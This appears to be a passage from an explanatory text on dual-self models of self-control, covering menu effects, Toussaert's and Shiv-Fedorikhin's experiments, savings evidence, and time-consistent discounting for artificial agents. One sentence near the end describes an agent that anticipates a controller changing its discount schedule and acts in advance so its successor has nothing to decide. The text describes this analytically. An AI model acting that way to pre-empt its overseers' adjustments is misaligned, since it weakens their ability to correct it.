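Fudenberg and Levine prefer a cost of self-control that rises more than proportionally with the immediate pleasure forgone, arguing that self-control is a limited resource. An option that nobody chooses can then change which of the other options a person picks. Suppose broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream have total values of 10, 8 and 1 before any cost of self-control, and give immediate pleasures of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that the cost is the square of the difference between the greatest immediate pleasure available and that of the option chosen. When all three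 are available, the person picks frozen yogurt, which is worth 7 after the cost, compared with 6 for broccoli and 1 for ice cream. If ice cream is removed, the person picks broccoli, which is now worth 9, compared with 8 for frozen yogurt.

- If only broccoli and yogurt are available, broccoli is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and yogurt 8, so the person eats broccoli.
- If ice cream is available too, broccoli is worth 10 − 4 = 6, yogurt 8 − 1 = 7 and ice cream 1, so the person eats yogurt.

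Gul and Pesendorfer's agent never reverses its choice in this way, because it compares meals by their u + v, which does not depend on the menu. The last self in a game doesn't either, because it applies the same vector to whatever is available.

The two selves have the same preferences about the present step and differ only in whether they care about the future, so Fudenberg and Levine consider the long-run self's utility the "obvious welfare criterion". The argument depends on their shared preferences, because if the short-run self enjoyed things that the long-run self did not, someone would again have to choose whose utility counts.

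If the short-run self is completely myopic, adding an empty step between an action and its reward removes the temptation, because the short-run self no longer cares about the reward. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, call their earlier model "excessively sensitive" to such changes in timing. They correct this by giving the short-run self some concern for the future, and add a variable that tracks how much self-control the person has used recently.

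### What tests have found

The sharpest test is whether people pay to remove an option that they expect to refuse. In 2002 Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence about self-control in this sense. Séverine Toussaert supplied some in 2018. Before doing a tedious task, her subjects ranked menus with and without access to a story that could tempt them during it. Between a quarter and a third preferred having no access although they expected to resist, as people with costly self-control would. She then gave some of them access anyway, and virtually all resisted.

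This is good evidence that the game leaves something out for a sizeable minority. It does not rule out the game for everyone else, and a version with uncertainty can reproduce part of the result. If self 1 in the three-step example thinks self 2 will wait with probability 0.9, continuing is worth 8.6 and binding self 2 is worth 9, so self 1 would give up as much as 0.4 in value to remove an option that self 2 will probably refuse. A test therefore has to measure how sure people are that they would resist.

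In an experiment that Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin published in 1999, people chose between chocolate cake and fruit while remembering a number. Of those with a seven-digit number, 63 per cent chose cake, compared with 41 per cent of those with a two-digit number. With photographs instead of real desserts, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, not a significant difference. Dual-self models explain the effect of the longer number naturally, because remembering it uses up resources that self-control needs. But Fudenberg and Levine concede that a quasi-hyperbolic model could explain the effect too, if β falls when the mind is busy.

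Evidence from savings is less direct. Narayana Kocherlakota pointed out that in a simple market, a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent would hold either only assets it can sell early or only assets it cannot. An illiquid asset does not bind a later self that also has liquid savings to spend, so the agent would pay nothing extra for it. Real households hold both kinds, such as houses and bank deposits. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would too, because each unit it locks away reduces the amount that tempts it, even if it would not have spent that unit. For the same reason, a small compulsory pension can help this agent even if it already saves more than the pension requires. But households also keep money in the bank for emergencies, which the simple market leaves out.

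Shefrin, who is not a neutral judge because he helped to invent the two-system approach, concludes from three decades of evidence that it describes people better than the game does. Ainslie, whose personal rules appeared among the equilibria of endless games, takes the opposite view. He argues that bargaining between successive selves can produce self-control without a separate faculty of will, though he accepts that it does not yield a unique prediction. The choice of model depends largely on the question being studied. The models largely agree when people can only give in or remove the temptation. If people often resist, or if the value of removing a temptation matters, the game is likely to underestimate what a restriction is worth to them.

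### Avoiding the game by design

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its discount matrix, and Lattimore and Hutter would choose a time-consistent one. The designer can then pick any discount vector for the first self, as long as every later self uses the part of that vector that covers the time still ahead.

The designer gives up less than it may seem, because the agent can still become more patient with age, as it does with power discounting, and so keep a reason to explore. The designer can also follow Legg and Hutter in giving every step a weight of 1 and expressing any preference about timing through the rewards themselves, as long as the remaining rewards shrink towards zero.

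A designer who requires the selves to agree loses a fixed planning horizon that moves with the agent. The designer may want an agent that never sacrifices anything for a reward 20 or more steps away. A constant horizon of 20 steps does this but makes the selves disagree. Geometric discounting with a factor of 0.95 has the same total weight and is consistent, but it puts about 36 per cent of that weight on rewards at least 20 steps away. A fixed lifetime is also consistent and has a sharp limit, but the limit does not move, so the agent eventually reaches it.

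Discount schedules that depend on the date also need a reliable clock. If an agent uses power discounting with an exponent of 2 and a restart at step 100 sets its clock back to 1, its discount factor for the next step drops from 0.98 to 0.25. It may then abandon plans it made just before the restart.

The designer also loses the freedom to change the schedule later. Lattimore and Hutter mention that an explicit discount matrix has the advantage of letting a controller adjust how short-sighted the agent is. If the controller does this while the agent is running, the selves before and after the change will usually disagree. An agent that expects the change is again playing a game with its future selves, and may give up reward so that its successor has nothing to decide, as self 1 does in the three-step example.

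Finally, giving an agent a consistent schedule does not resolve conflicts between the selves of the person it serves. A program that divides the cake for someone with β = 0.5 must still choose between the shares the first self prefers and equal shares. If the person can override the program at step 2, it must also predict what self 2 will do, so its designer still needs the game model.
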